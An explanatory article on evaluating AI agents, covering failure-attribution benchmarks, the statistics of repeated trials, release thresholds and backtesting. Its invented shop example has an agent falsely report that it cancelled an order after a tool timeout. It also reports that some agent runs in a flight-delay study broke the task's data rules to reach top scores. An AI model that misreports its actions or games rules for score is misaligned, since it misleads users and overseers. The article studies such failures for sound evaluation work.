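Researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

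The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ±10 points, and most scores can't be distinguished from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general agent benchmarks. The test may also understate what people and models can do. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

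The human labels also needed work before they were usable. Before discussion, researchers agreed on an estimated 53% of preferences, barely better than chance. Discussion and filtering for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large score gap raised it to 77%. If Baig and colleagues had used the first round of labels, even a perfect judge of research would have scored poorly.

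## Finding the step where a run went wrong

A judge's verdict shows that a trace failed, but not which step to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the agent responsible for a failed trace and the decisive step, where the failure began. Most research on it concerns systems in which several agents work together. In Magentic-One, for example, an orchestrator plans the task and passes work to agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. In a system with one agent, like the invented shop's, researchers can identify a component instead, such as the part that plans or the part that calls tools.

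### Three meanings of the decisive step

Researchers define the decisive step in different ways, which can change the answer. Consider another invented conversation at the shop.

1. A customer asks the agent to cancel her kettle.
2. The agent searches for her orders under a misspelt email address and finds nothing.
3. It searches again with the correct address and finds order 1041, a kettle at £38.
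4. It asks whether to cancel order 1041 for a refund of £54.
5. The customer agrees.
6. The agent calls `cancel_order` for order 1041. The tool times out and reports that a second attempt may work.
7. The agent tells the customer that it has cancelled the order, and the conversation ends.

The kettle ships the next day. The earliest error is the misspelt address at step 2, and a reviewer who marks only the first failure would choose it, but the agent fixed that error at step 3. The earliest error it never fixed is the wrong refund at step 4, although quoting £38 instead would not have stopped the kettle from shipping. To change the result, the agent would have had to act differently at step 7, for example by retrying the cancellation.

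*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. The benchmark's goal is to find the step whose correction would have changed the result. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes this definition as a procedure, in which one keeps everything before a step fixed, replaces the agent's action at that step with a correct one, and reruns the system from there. If the run now succeeds, the step was a decisive error, and the earliest such step is the answer.

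*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark that instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. This can shift the blame to a different agent. Suppose the shop had a second agent to check every confirmation against the database, and it missed the false one at step 7. The shop could still have rescued the cancellation until then, so the second agent's missed check would be the decisive step.

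These differences matter in real traces too. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure in 88 Who&When runs. The step they identified matched the benchmark's label in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. In most of those 11, the agents had repaired the labelled error, and a different one had caused the failure. Claude labelled the errors. The researchers reviewed the 11 later cases by hand but report no check of Claude's agreement with human annotators.

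### Measuring accuracy

Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed traces for which a method names the right agent. Step-level accuracy is the share for which it names the right step. Some researchers also accept near misses, up to a tolerance of δ steps:

step-level accuracy within δ = traces where |predicted step − labelled step| ≤ δ / all failed traces

These scores mean little unless you know how long the traces are. In a trace of 30 steps, a random guess finds the right step about 3% of the time. With a tolerance of three steps, it succeeds about 23% of the time if the labelled step is near the middle. In a trace of nine steps with the error at step 5, seven of the nine steps would count as correct under the same tolerance.

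A near miss can still help a reviewer, who will probably read the surrounding steps, but it is less useful to a program that edits only the step it receives.

### What full traces add

Who&When contains 184 failed runs: 126 from agent teams that a program assembled for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, which has hand-designed roles. GPT-4o named the right agent in just over half of cases and the right step in about 13%. *TRAIL*, also from 2025, set the broader task of finding every error in a trace. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) summarises TRAIL's result as showing that the models of the time failed significantly at debugging agents automatically.

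Some of the difficulty arose because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. If an agent didn't use a customer's address, for example, the log may not show whether the agent saw it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from these logs.

TraceElephant records the inputs, tool results and configuration of every agent. It contains 220 traces of failed runs from three systems: Magentic-One, the automatic team builder Captain-Agent, and the coding agent SWE-Agent. GPT-4o found the step where the run went wrong in 28% of the traces when it read them in full, and in 16% when it saw only the agents' outputs. Its accuracy at identifying the agent at fault fell less, from 62% to 51%, perhaps because an agent's role is easier to infer than the reason for one of its actions.

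The benchmark's headline figure is a 76% improvement from full traces. This is a relative gain: accuracy rose from about 17% to 30% for a method in which an agent looks up parts of the trace as needed. That is a large gain from better logging alone, but the method was still wrong in 70% of cases.

### Reading the whole trace, one step at a time or by halves

Several methods differ mainly in how much of the trace the judge receives at once. The table gives their results on TraceElephant with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o also received the task's correct answer or test results.

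| Method | How it works | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | The judge reads everything and names one step | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | The judge reads forward and stops at the first step it blames | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Search by halves | The judge picks the half containing the error, then repeats | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Browsing agent | An agent opens the steps it wants to inspect | 65.9% | 30.3% |
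| Browsing and replay | The agent also tests up to three candidate steps by rerunning them | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Searching by halves does badly, probably because the judge can't recover from choosing the wrong half. The choice is also hard when the error is in one half and the evidence for it is in the other. When the judge wasn't given the correct answer to the task, step-level accuracy fell by about four to six points for every method. The shop would have an advantage here, since its database shows whether the cancellation worked.

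The ranking of methods depends on the model and the set-up. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, and found that judging step by step was more accurate than reading the whole trace at once. On TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs, the model found the right step 29% of the time with step-by-step judging and 15% with the whole trace.

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark in different papers. Chen and colleagues report 23.1% step-level accuracy for GPT-4o when it read whole Magentic-One traces without the correct answer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.8% for what appears to be the same test, using half of the traces. Differences in prompts or in how much of each step the model saw could explain the gap. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more informative than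 comparisons between papers.

Early errors are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One runs, the attribution method found the decisive step 8% of the time when it was in the first third of the run and 52% of the time when it was in the last third. Late errors often leave obvious evidence, such as a failed command, while a bad plan can look reasonable until much later. This is a serious weakness because Wang, Wen and colleagues found that errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run.

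### Shortening the trace before judging it

Long traces are expensive to judge and contain a lot of irrelevant text. Phan, Wang and colleagues developed LiteTrajEval at Huawei and describe it in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026). It compresses each trace to at most 50,000 characters and then calls a judge once.

The compression keeps the order of the steps but shortens their contents. A language model first reads outputs from past runs and writes rules for recognising errors and warnings. Ordinary code then applies these rules to each new trace, replaces repeated text with references, and shortens routine outputs before suspicious ones. Finally, the judge reports candidate steps and explains what went wrong.

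Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, which uses several model calls per trace. They used 44 failed Magentic-One traces and 29 from τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the judge for both methods. LiteTrajEval's candidates came within three steps of 83% of the labelled failures in the Magentic-One traces, compared with 45% for AgentRx. On the retail traces, the figures were 82% and 59%. Judging all 73 traces cost about $0.42 with LiteTrajEval and $2.46 with AgentRx.

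These percentages are not step-level accuracy, because they leave out traces in which the method reported no failure, and a method can name several candidates without a penalty for wrong ones. The test contained only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often LiteTrajEval would report faults in a successful run. The rules alone flagged a problem in only 31% of the retail failures, which suggests that much of the detection depends on the judge.

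*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, which selects unusual steps instead of shortening all of them. DuoTrace trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct steps from successful runs. The network tends to reconstruct unfamiliar steps badly, so a large error suggests something abnormal happened. DuoTrace keeps the 20% of steps with the largest errors, along with the steps that directly led to or followed from them, and sends these to a judge.

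On Who&When's 184 runs, this filter improved all six attribution methods the researchers tried. On average, agent-level accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points and step-level accuracy by 7.7. The best combination found the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 50.0%. On another benchmark, LongRCA's RealWorld set, the same combination found the right step only 22.9% of the time, up from 9.4% without the filter.

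An unusual step may not be the cause of a failure, and a harmful step may look normal. The shop's agent writes "I've cancelled your order" in every successful cancellation, so a filter based mainly on wording could easily discard the false confirmation at step 7.

### Learning from failed traces without step labels

Another approach uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes for each piece of text as it reads a trace. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained simple classifiers on these activations. They found that the activations contained enough information to identify the responsible step even when the model did not name it in its answer.

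SOAP, a method by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, uses activations and learns from runs known to have failed, without labels for the decisive steps. Most steps in a failed run are still ordinary. SOAP finds patterns in the activations across many runs and gives a high error score to steps that poorly match a selected group of these patterns.

But the strangest step may be a consequence of the original error. If the shop's agent picked the wrong order, for example, a later series of failed lookups might look more suspicious than the choice itself. SOAP therefore passes some of the later steps' scores back to the step they depend on:

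final score = own error score + γ × weighted average of later error scores

The weights come from the model's attention to the earlier step when it processes each later one. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the later scores to pass back.

With the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of Who&When's automatically assembled runs and 34.5% of its Magentic-One runs. ErrorProbe, the best competing method with the same model, reached 39.7% and 21.8%. On TraceElephant, SOAP scored 35.7% on Captain-Agent runs and 23.2% on Magentic-One runs. ErrorProbe did better on those Magentic-One runs when it used GPT-4o, scoring 28.3%.

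In practice, SOAP needs some labels, because the researchers chose its settings using labelled traces from a separate fifth of each dataset. The test sets were also small. One had only 29 runs, half of Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs, so a score of 34.5% on it has a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also avoids step labels, by comparing how likely an action is under a model trained by reinforcement learning and under an earlier version of the same model. Actions that the training made more likely get higher scores, and a low score suggests a mistake. The paper reports step-level accuracy approaching that of a method trained for failure attribution. The comparison requires access to both versions of the model.

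Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, does use step labels. It trains a small network on the activations of Qwen3.5-27B and ranks the steps in each trace. The table shows how often each method put the labelled step first.

| Benchmark | Traces | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, whole trace | GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatic teams | 124 | 16% | 27% | 32% | 45% |
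| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | 6% | 18% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 85 | 13% | 15% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 90 | 6% | 8% | 16% | 27% |
| Who&When Pro | 1,251 | 26% | 33% | 64% | 91% |

Scores on the last benchmark are much higher partly because of how it was built. *Who&When Pro* (2026) starts with successful runs, replays each one exactly up to a chosen point and then inserts a single error. This produced 12,326 failed traces whose decisive steps are known with certainty. *AgenTracer* also used inserted errors and reruns to label traces, then trained a small attribution model on them.

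ReCast's 91% score is a poor guide to how it would perform on a shop's real failures. Inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make themselves, and ReCast had trained on other traces from Who&When Pro, so it had already seen errors inserted in the same way. Random guessing also reached 26%, which means there were relatively few steps to choose from.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

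Most of these methods never test whether changing the blamed step would have changed the result. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a claim about what caused a failure needs this test, or a method validated against such tests. To run this test, a researcher restores the system to the moment before the suspected error, changes only the suspected step and lets the run continue.

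The shop's engineers could use a test copy in which order 1041 is pending and the tool has just timed out. They would make the agent retry at step 7 and check whether the order ends up cancelled. They would also need to rerun the step without the change, because an agent may behave differently on another attempt. In an invented example, nine of ten reruns succeed with the forced retry and four of ten succeed without it. The retry seems to help, but not to account for all nine successes.

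Restoring a run exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then compared what happened after restoring each state with what had happened in the original run. The two differed in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time.

The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, which determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 cases matched. Comparing several restored copies would have missed the problem, because they all matched each other. The errors didn't change any final grade in this experiment. However, the experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, so the errors' effect on real agents is unknown.

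TraceElephant's replay method reruns the system up to a suspected error, changes the agent's input to avoid the mistake, and checks only the next three steps. This raised step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% when the method had the correct answer, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it didn't. Chen and colleagues stop after three steps because later behaviour varies too much and many runs fail even after a correction. The method therefore tests whether the local mistake goes away, which is easier than showing that the whole run would have succeeded.

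### How certain the human labels are

All these accuracy scores are based on the assumption that the human label is correct, but experts often disagree about it. Three annotators labelled TraceElephant's traces independently, then discussed the uncertain cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step.

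Experts disagreed more about MP-Bench, a set of 289 failed traces from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. Experts who can mark any number of steps have more opportunities to disagree than experts who must choose one. Still, some disagreements were about what the agent should have done, such as whether to search the web first or write code.

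MP-Bench therefore scores a method by how closely its ranking of steps matches the experts' ranking, in which the steps marked by the most experts come first. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One traces, compared with 0.13 for random ranking. On the shorter traces from automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random ranking. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. Their criticism of scoring against a single label is fair, but a score of 0.44 leaves a lot of room for improvement on the longer traces.

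Labels can also miss causes outside the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw logs of Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs and found that 26 had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of those crashed runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute four of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent. Those agents may have made real mistakes, but a developer who looked only at the labels would not know about the crash.

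### Guiding a reviewer or repairing the agent

These methods aren't accurate enough for a program to edit the blamed step and release the change without testing it. Even the best DuoTrace combination named the wrong step in half of Who&When's runs, and most accuracy scores on TraceElephant are lower. A program could try several repairs and keep one that works in repeated reruns, but finding the cause would then depend largely on the reruns.

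A ranked list is already useful to a reviewer, who could start with the listed steps and read further if none of them explains the failure. ReCast placed the labelled step among its top five in 78% of TraceElephant's Captain-Agent traces. DuoTrace selected a fifth of the steps, which included the labelled one in 91% of Who&When's Magentic-One runs and 98% of its other runs.

Reviewers can also look for evidence the agents ignored. In 68 of 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues found something in the trace that contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 60 of those, no agent acted on it. The timeout message at step 6 of the shop's conversation is an example.

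Knowing where an error began may not be enough to fix it. The same researchers estimated that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the error. Likewise, the shop's agent could send another false confirmation after a restart unless the shop also changed the harness.

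## Repeated trials and the statistics of variable behaviour

An agent may cancel an order correctly in one trial and fail at the same request in the next. A single trial per task is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the agent is, and a small difference in score between two versions may be due to chance. Repeated trials help with both problems, but how much depends on what the team wants to know.

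### Why identical inputs give different runs

The most familiar cause of variable behaviour is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how varied the choices are. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should in theory give the same output.

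In practice it often doesn't. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, attribute this partly to numerical effects and to batching, in which a server processes requests from different users together. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the batch size can change that order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the software picks.

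The model then reads that token as part of its input, so one small difference can lead to others. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe a coding agent that attempted the same task twice at temperature zero. The runs matched for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

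Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses on 500 coding tasks, ten times at temperature zero and ten times at each model's recommended setting. At temperature zero, runs took longer to diverge, but their scores were no steadier. It also cut one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that tests at temperature zero but serves customers at another setting may therefore measure a different success rate from the one its customers get.

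Tools and data also change between runs. At the invented shop, an order may ship between two trials, or the order system may time out in only one of them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares these varying results to "flaky" software tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail without any change to the program. To reproduce a failure, developers have to control, replay or at least log whatever varied.

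The model itself may change without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed their agents' versions and model names but could not fix the builds, load and routing behind the hosted models. If the shop compares today's score with last month's, it may mistake a change at the provider for an effect of its own work. It can reduce this risk by alternating runs of the old and new versions on the same day.

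Many of these differences are harmless. Mandl and colleagues suggest asking which ones affect later steps. The shop's agent can word its messages differently in every trial as long as it gets consent, cancels the right order and reports the result correctly.

### Why every trial needs a clean start

Most of the calculations below assume that trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect another. Data left over from an earlier trial breaks this assumption, and so does a shared fault. Anthropic's example is several trials failing because the machine has too little memory. Ten such failures are evidence of one problem with the machine and provide almost no information about the agent.

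Bhardwaj (2026) warns in *AgentAssay* that some providers store their responses and reuse them for identical inputs, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each run its own container, an isolated environment with fixed processor and memory limits, and scored the result where the agent could not access the scoring. Besides restoring the database, the shop could clear stored responses and start a new session before each trial.

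### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens over several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task c times in n trials, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds in seven of ten trials and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three trials. Only one choice contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 99.2%. In 35 choices all three trials succeeded, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%.

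Cubing the observed success rate instead of using the formula above gives too high a figure on average. Here, cubing the observed 70% gives 34.3%. If the agent's true success rate were 70%, the cubed rates from repeated sets of ten trials would average about 38.6%, while the formula's results would average the correct 34.3%.

A larger error comes from pooling the tasks before estimating pass^k. Suppose the shop has 50 cancellation tasks. The agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 50% of the time on the rest, an average of 70%. The chance of three successes in a row is 72.9% for an easy task and 12.5% for a hard one. The correct pass^3 is the average of the two, 42.7%, whereas cubing the pooled 70% gives 34.3%. The pooled figure is too low because most failures come from the 25 hard tasks rather than being spread evenly across all 50.

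Bjarnason and colleagues tested one agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on average. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^5, the probability of succeeding in all five trials, would have been about 0.5%. It was actually 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time. Its pass@5, the probability of succeeding at least once in five trials, was 52.9%.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. Pass@k is also useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, as a programmer often can by running tests on each one. The shop can't cancel a customer's order three times and keep the best result, so pass^k suits it better.

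### Variation between tasks and within them

A pass rate can be too high because the agent was lucky in its trials or because the tasks are easier than the requests customers usually make. Repeating the trials reduces only the first kind of error.

For the shop's 50 tasks, the variance within tasks is the average of p(1 − p), where p is each task's success rate. That is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. The variance between tasks is 0.04, because every task's rate is 0.2 above or below the average. If the shop runs n trials of each task, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the pass rate) is:

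standard error = √[(0.04 + 0.17/n) / 50]

The standard error is 6.5 percentage points with one trial of each task and 3.4 with ten. More trials can't bring it below 2.8, because a different set of 50 tasks might have been easier or harder. The shop would do better to run its 500 trials on 500 different tasks, if it can write that many, which would lower the standard error to 2.0 points.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

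Repeated trials are much more useful for comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks. A hard task is usually hard for both versions, so most of the variation between tasks cancels out when the shop subtracts one score from the other.

Suppose a new version raises the success rate on the 25 hard tasks from 50% to 60% and leaves the easy ones at 90%. The overall rate rises from 70% to 75%. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

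| Estimate | 1 trial per task | 10 trials per task | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version's pass rate on tasks of this kind | 6.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Difference, with a separate set of 50 tasks for each version | 8.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Difference, with the same 50 tasks for both | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

With one trial per task, testing both versions on the same tasks barely reduces the standard error, because most of the variation comes from chance differences between trials of the same task. With ten trials per task, using the same tasks cuts the standard error from 4.4 to 2.7. Even so, the shop would need about 25 trials of each task with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point improvement.

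Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports a similar pattern for real models. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis treats their results as unrelated. Either matching results problem by problem or averaging scores over repeated answers lowers the required difference to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2–4 points.

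Wang also suggests a rule of thumb for comparing two models with one answer per question, which is that the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly that of one model's score. By this rule, two agents that pass about 70% of 50 tasks would have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The shop's invented tasks would require 16 points, because half of them are as unpredictable as a coin toss. The rule comes from measurements of many pairs of models on tests of correctness, so it may not hold for judgements of tone or helpfulness.

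### McNemar's test

When each version has attempted each task once, McNemar's test can show whether the difference between the versions is larger than chance would explain. Suppose the shop has another set of 200 tasks on which the agent behaves more consistently.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 130 | 10 |
| Old version fails | 25 | 35 |

The pass rate rose from 70% to 77.5%. The test ignores the 165 tasks on which the versions agree and looks only at the other 35. If neither version were better, each of these would be equally likely to favour either one. The usual statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

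(25 − 10)² / (25 + 10) ≈ 6.4

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. An exact calculation gives a 1.7% probability of a split at least this uneven. Ignoring the matching would give about 9%, which might lead the shop to dismiss a real improvement.

Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, made a matched comparison of this kind by running five coding agents on the same 300 software issues with and without an automatic diagnosis of the fault. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the diagnosis raised the share of resolved issues from 48.5% to 70.9%, and the agents resolved about 11 additional issues for each one they no longer resolved. In repeated trials, every run with the diagnosis did significantly better than every run without it.

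Individual changes mean much less than the overall split. If the shop ran the same unchanged agent twice on its original 50 tasks, about 17 would get a different verdict the second time. A developer who attributed each of these changes to a fix or a new fault would mostly be misinterpreting random variation.

### Clustered errors

McNemar's test needs one result per task from each version. With repeated trials, the shop can calculate the difference between the two versions' success rates on each task and test whether the average difference is zero. Treating ten trials of 50 tasks as 500 independent results would understate the standard error of a single version's score, giving 2.0 points instead of the correct 3.4.

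The same problem arises when tasks resemble each other. Suppose the 50 tasks were really ten scenarios, each in five different wordings, and the success rates of tasks from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average would be larger by a factor of:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

With ten trials, the standard error would rise from 3.4 to 5.8 points. The corrected figure is called a clustered standard error. When the groups are the same size, the shop can calculate it by averaging the results within each scenario and measuring how much the ten averages vary, though the estimate will be rough with so few groups. Wang calls the correction potentially important but does not apply it, so some of the published noise estimates may be too low.

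### How much agents vary in practice

In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent's best and worst scores in ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. By the sample-size rule described earlier, a team would need about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Each score was an average over 500 tasks, so scores on 50 tasks should vary roughly three times as much.

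*MM-ToolSandBox* reports similar figures, with a standard deviation over three complete runs of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. Three runs are too few to measure this well, and the true standard deviation for GPT-5.4 could plausibly be from 0.6 to 7.6 points. When a judge graded the same stored traces three times, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.8–0.95 points, so the judge can add as much variation as the agent.

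An agent's score on a single task can vary much more between runs than its average over many tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of a task and 0.10 in another. Variation was highest on complex tasks involving several applications, where an early mistake has more chances to affect later steps.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied one task in more depth, asking agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and scored the finished programs on data the agents had not seen, using a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, while the average scores of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095.

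Comparisons based on three runs would therefore often be wrong. When two agents used the same model, the weaker one came out ahead in 28–44% of all possible three-run comparisons. Detecting the observed differences between agents would take an estimated 39 to 113 runs of each.

Keeping the best of three runs still produced a better program, improving the typical result by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to a larger model did. But ten of the 312 runs had broken the task's rules about data, and these included the seven highest scores. A team that keeps the best run without checking how the agent achieved its score is especially likely to pick one that broke the rules.

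### AgentAssay and tests that stop early

Running dozens of trials after every change is expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 trials of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000–75,000 at $5–15 per trial. In March 2026, Bhardwaj released AgentAssay, a testing framework designed to reduce the number of trials.

A test based on repeated trials can return one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above a chosen threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of trials. With 50 trials, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 200 trials, the lower end just exceeds 85%, so the agent passes.

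When comparing a new version with an old one, AgentAssay reports a failure only if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. A result that is not significant counts as a pass only if the test had enough trials to detect a drop large enough to matter. A failure blocks the release, and an inconclusive result goes to a person.

To save trials, AgentAssay uses a sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test adds up the evidence after each trial and stops once there is enough. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. The score starts at zero and changes as follows:

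- each success adds log(0.80/0.90) = −0.12
- each failure adds log(0.20/0.10) = +0.69
- the agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it reaches +2.89

One failure cancels out about six successes. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row to fail. An agent with a true success rate of either 90% or 80% would need about 54 trials on average, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test. At 85%, halfway between the two, the average is about 80. The pass and fail limits account for checking the results after every trial. If the shop instead ran an ordinary significance test each time and stopped at the first significant result, it would get far too many false alarms.

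Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction, from 100 trials to 22 (78%), in an experiment with four models on shopping, customer-support and coding scenarios. The experiment was part of a project with 7,605 trials in total. But the agents succeeded in every trial, so the sequential test could stop as early as its limits allowed. The reduction would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

The perfect success rate also means the experiment contained no drop in quality to detect. AgentAssay summarises each trace as 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how long its answer was, and looks for changes in them. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while pass-or-fail testing detected none. However, a change in behaviour, such as slightly longer replies, may be harmless. The trials were also very short, averaging about 100 to 560 tokens depending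 on the model. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation.

The headline saving of 100% comes from analysing stored traces without running the agent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that stored traces can supply the old version's results, but that a new version has to be run to tell whether it is worse.

### Setting a release threshold

Even if an agent succeeds 99% of the time on each of 50 tasks, at least one task will fail in about 39% of runs, so a rule that blocks a release after any failure would stop many good versions. Blocking any version that scores lower than the previous one has the same problem, since an unchanged agent scores lower than its previous run almost half the time.

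Larson's idea of accepting one pass in three tries has the opposite problem. It measures pass@3, so an agent that succeeds on only half its tries would pass 87.5% of the time.

A better approach is to decide how often the shop can accept a false alarm, then work out the threshold. A regression suite uses the same tasks for every release, so only the variation within tasks matters. The shop first runs its current version many times to find its normal failure rate. For an assumed normal rate of 1% on every task, the table shows how often each rule would block an unchanged agent and one whose failure rate had risen to 5%.

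| Rule for the 50 tasks | Blocks the unchanged agent | Blocks the worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| One trial each, block at 1 failure | 39% | 92% |
| One trial each, block at 3 failures | 1.4% | 46% |
| Five trials each, block at 7 failures | 1.4% | 97% |

Raising the limit from one failure to three removes most false alarms, but the suite then misses more than half of the worse agents. Running five trials of each task solves both problems but costs five times as much. A team that releases 100 versions a year would then see one or two false alarms.

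A limit on total failures can miss a fault confined to one task. A change that broke one task completely without affecting the others would add five failures across the 250 trials, but the total would still stay below seven about 30% of the time. The shop can add a second rule that blocks a release if any task fails at least three of its five trials. With a normal failure rate of 1%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in 2,000 releases.

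The shop should measure the normal failure rate again whenever the tasks, tools or model change, and preferably run the current version alongside each new one. It also needs a stricter rule for serious failures. If there is even one cancellation without consent, someone should read the trace before release, whatever the total. Even if no such failure appeared in 250 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

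## Replaying real conversations before users are exposed

A regression suite covers only the requests someone thought to include. Before an A/B test exposes customers to a new version, a team can try it on past conversations, on simulated customers, or in the background of live conversations with its replies hidden. No customer sees the results, so a bad version does little harm as long as the team also blocks the agent's actions. How well these methods predict live results varies widely.

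### How a backtest works

A backtest replays stored conversations through a new version of the agent to see what it would have done. Fin, which makes a customer-service agent of the same name, does this for every change, even a one-line edit to a prompt. It runs a few thousand past conversations through both the current version and the candidate, giving each the same inputs. People read a sample of the paired answers. Judges then grade all the conversations in less than an hour.

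Because the inputs in a backtest are identical, the change accounts for any difference in the agent's average output over many conversations. Fin attributes every difference to the change, but a single answer can also differ because the agent varies from run to run.

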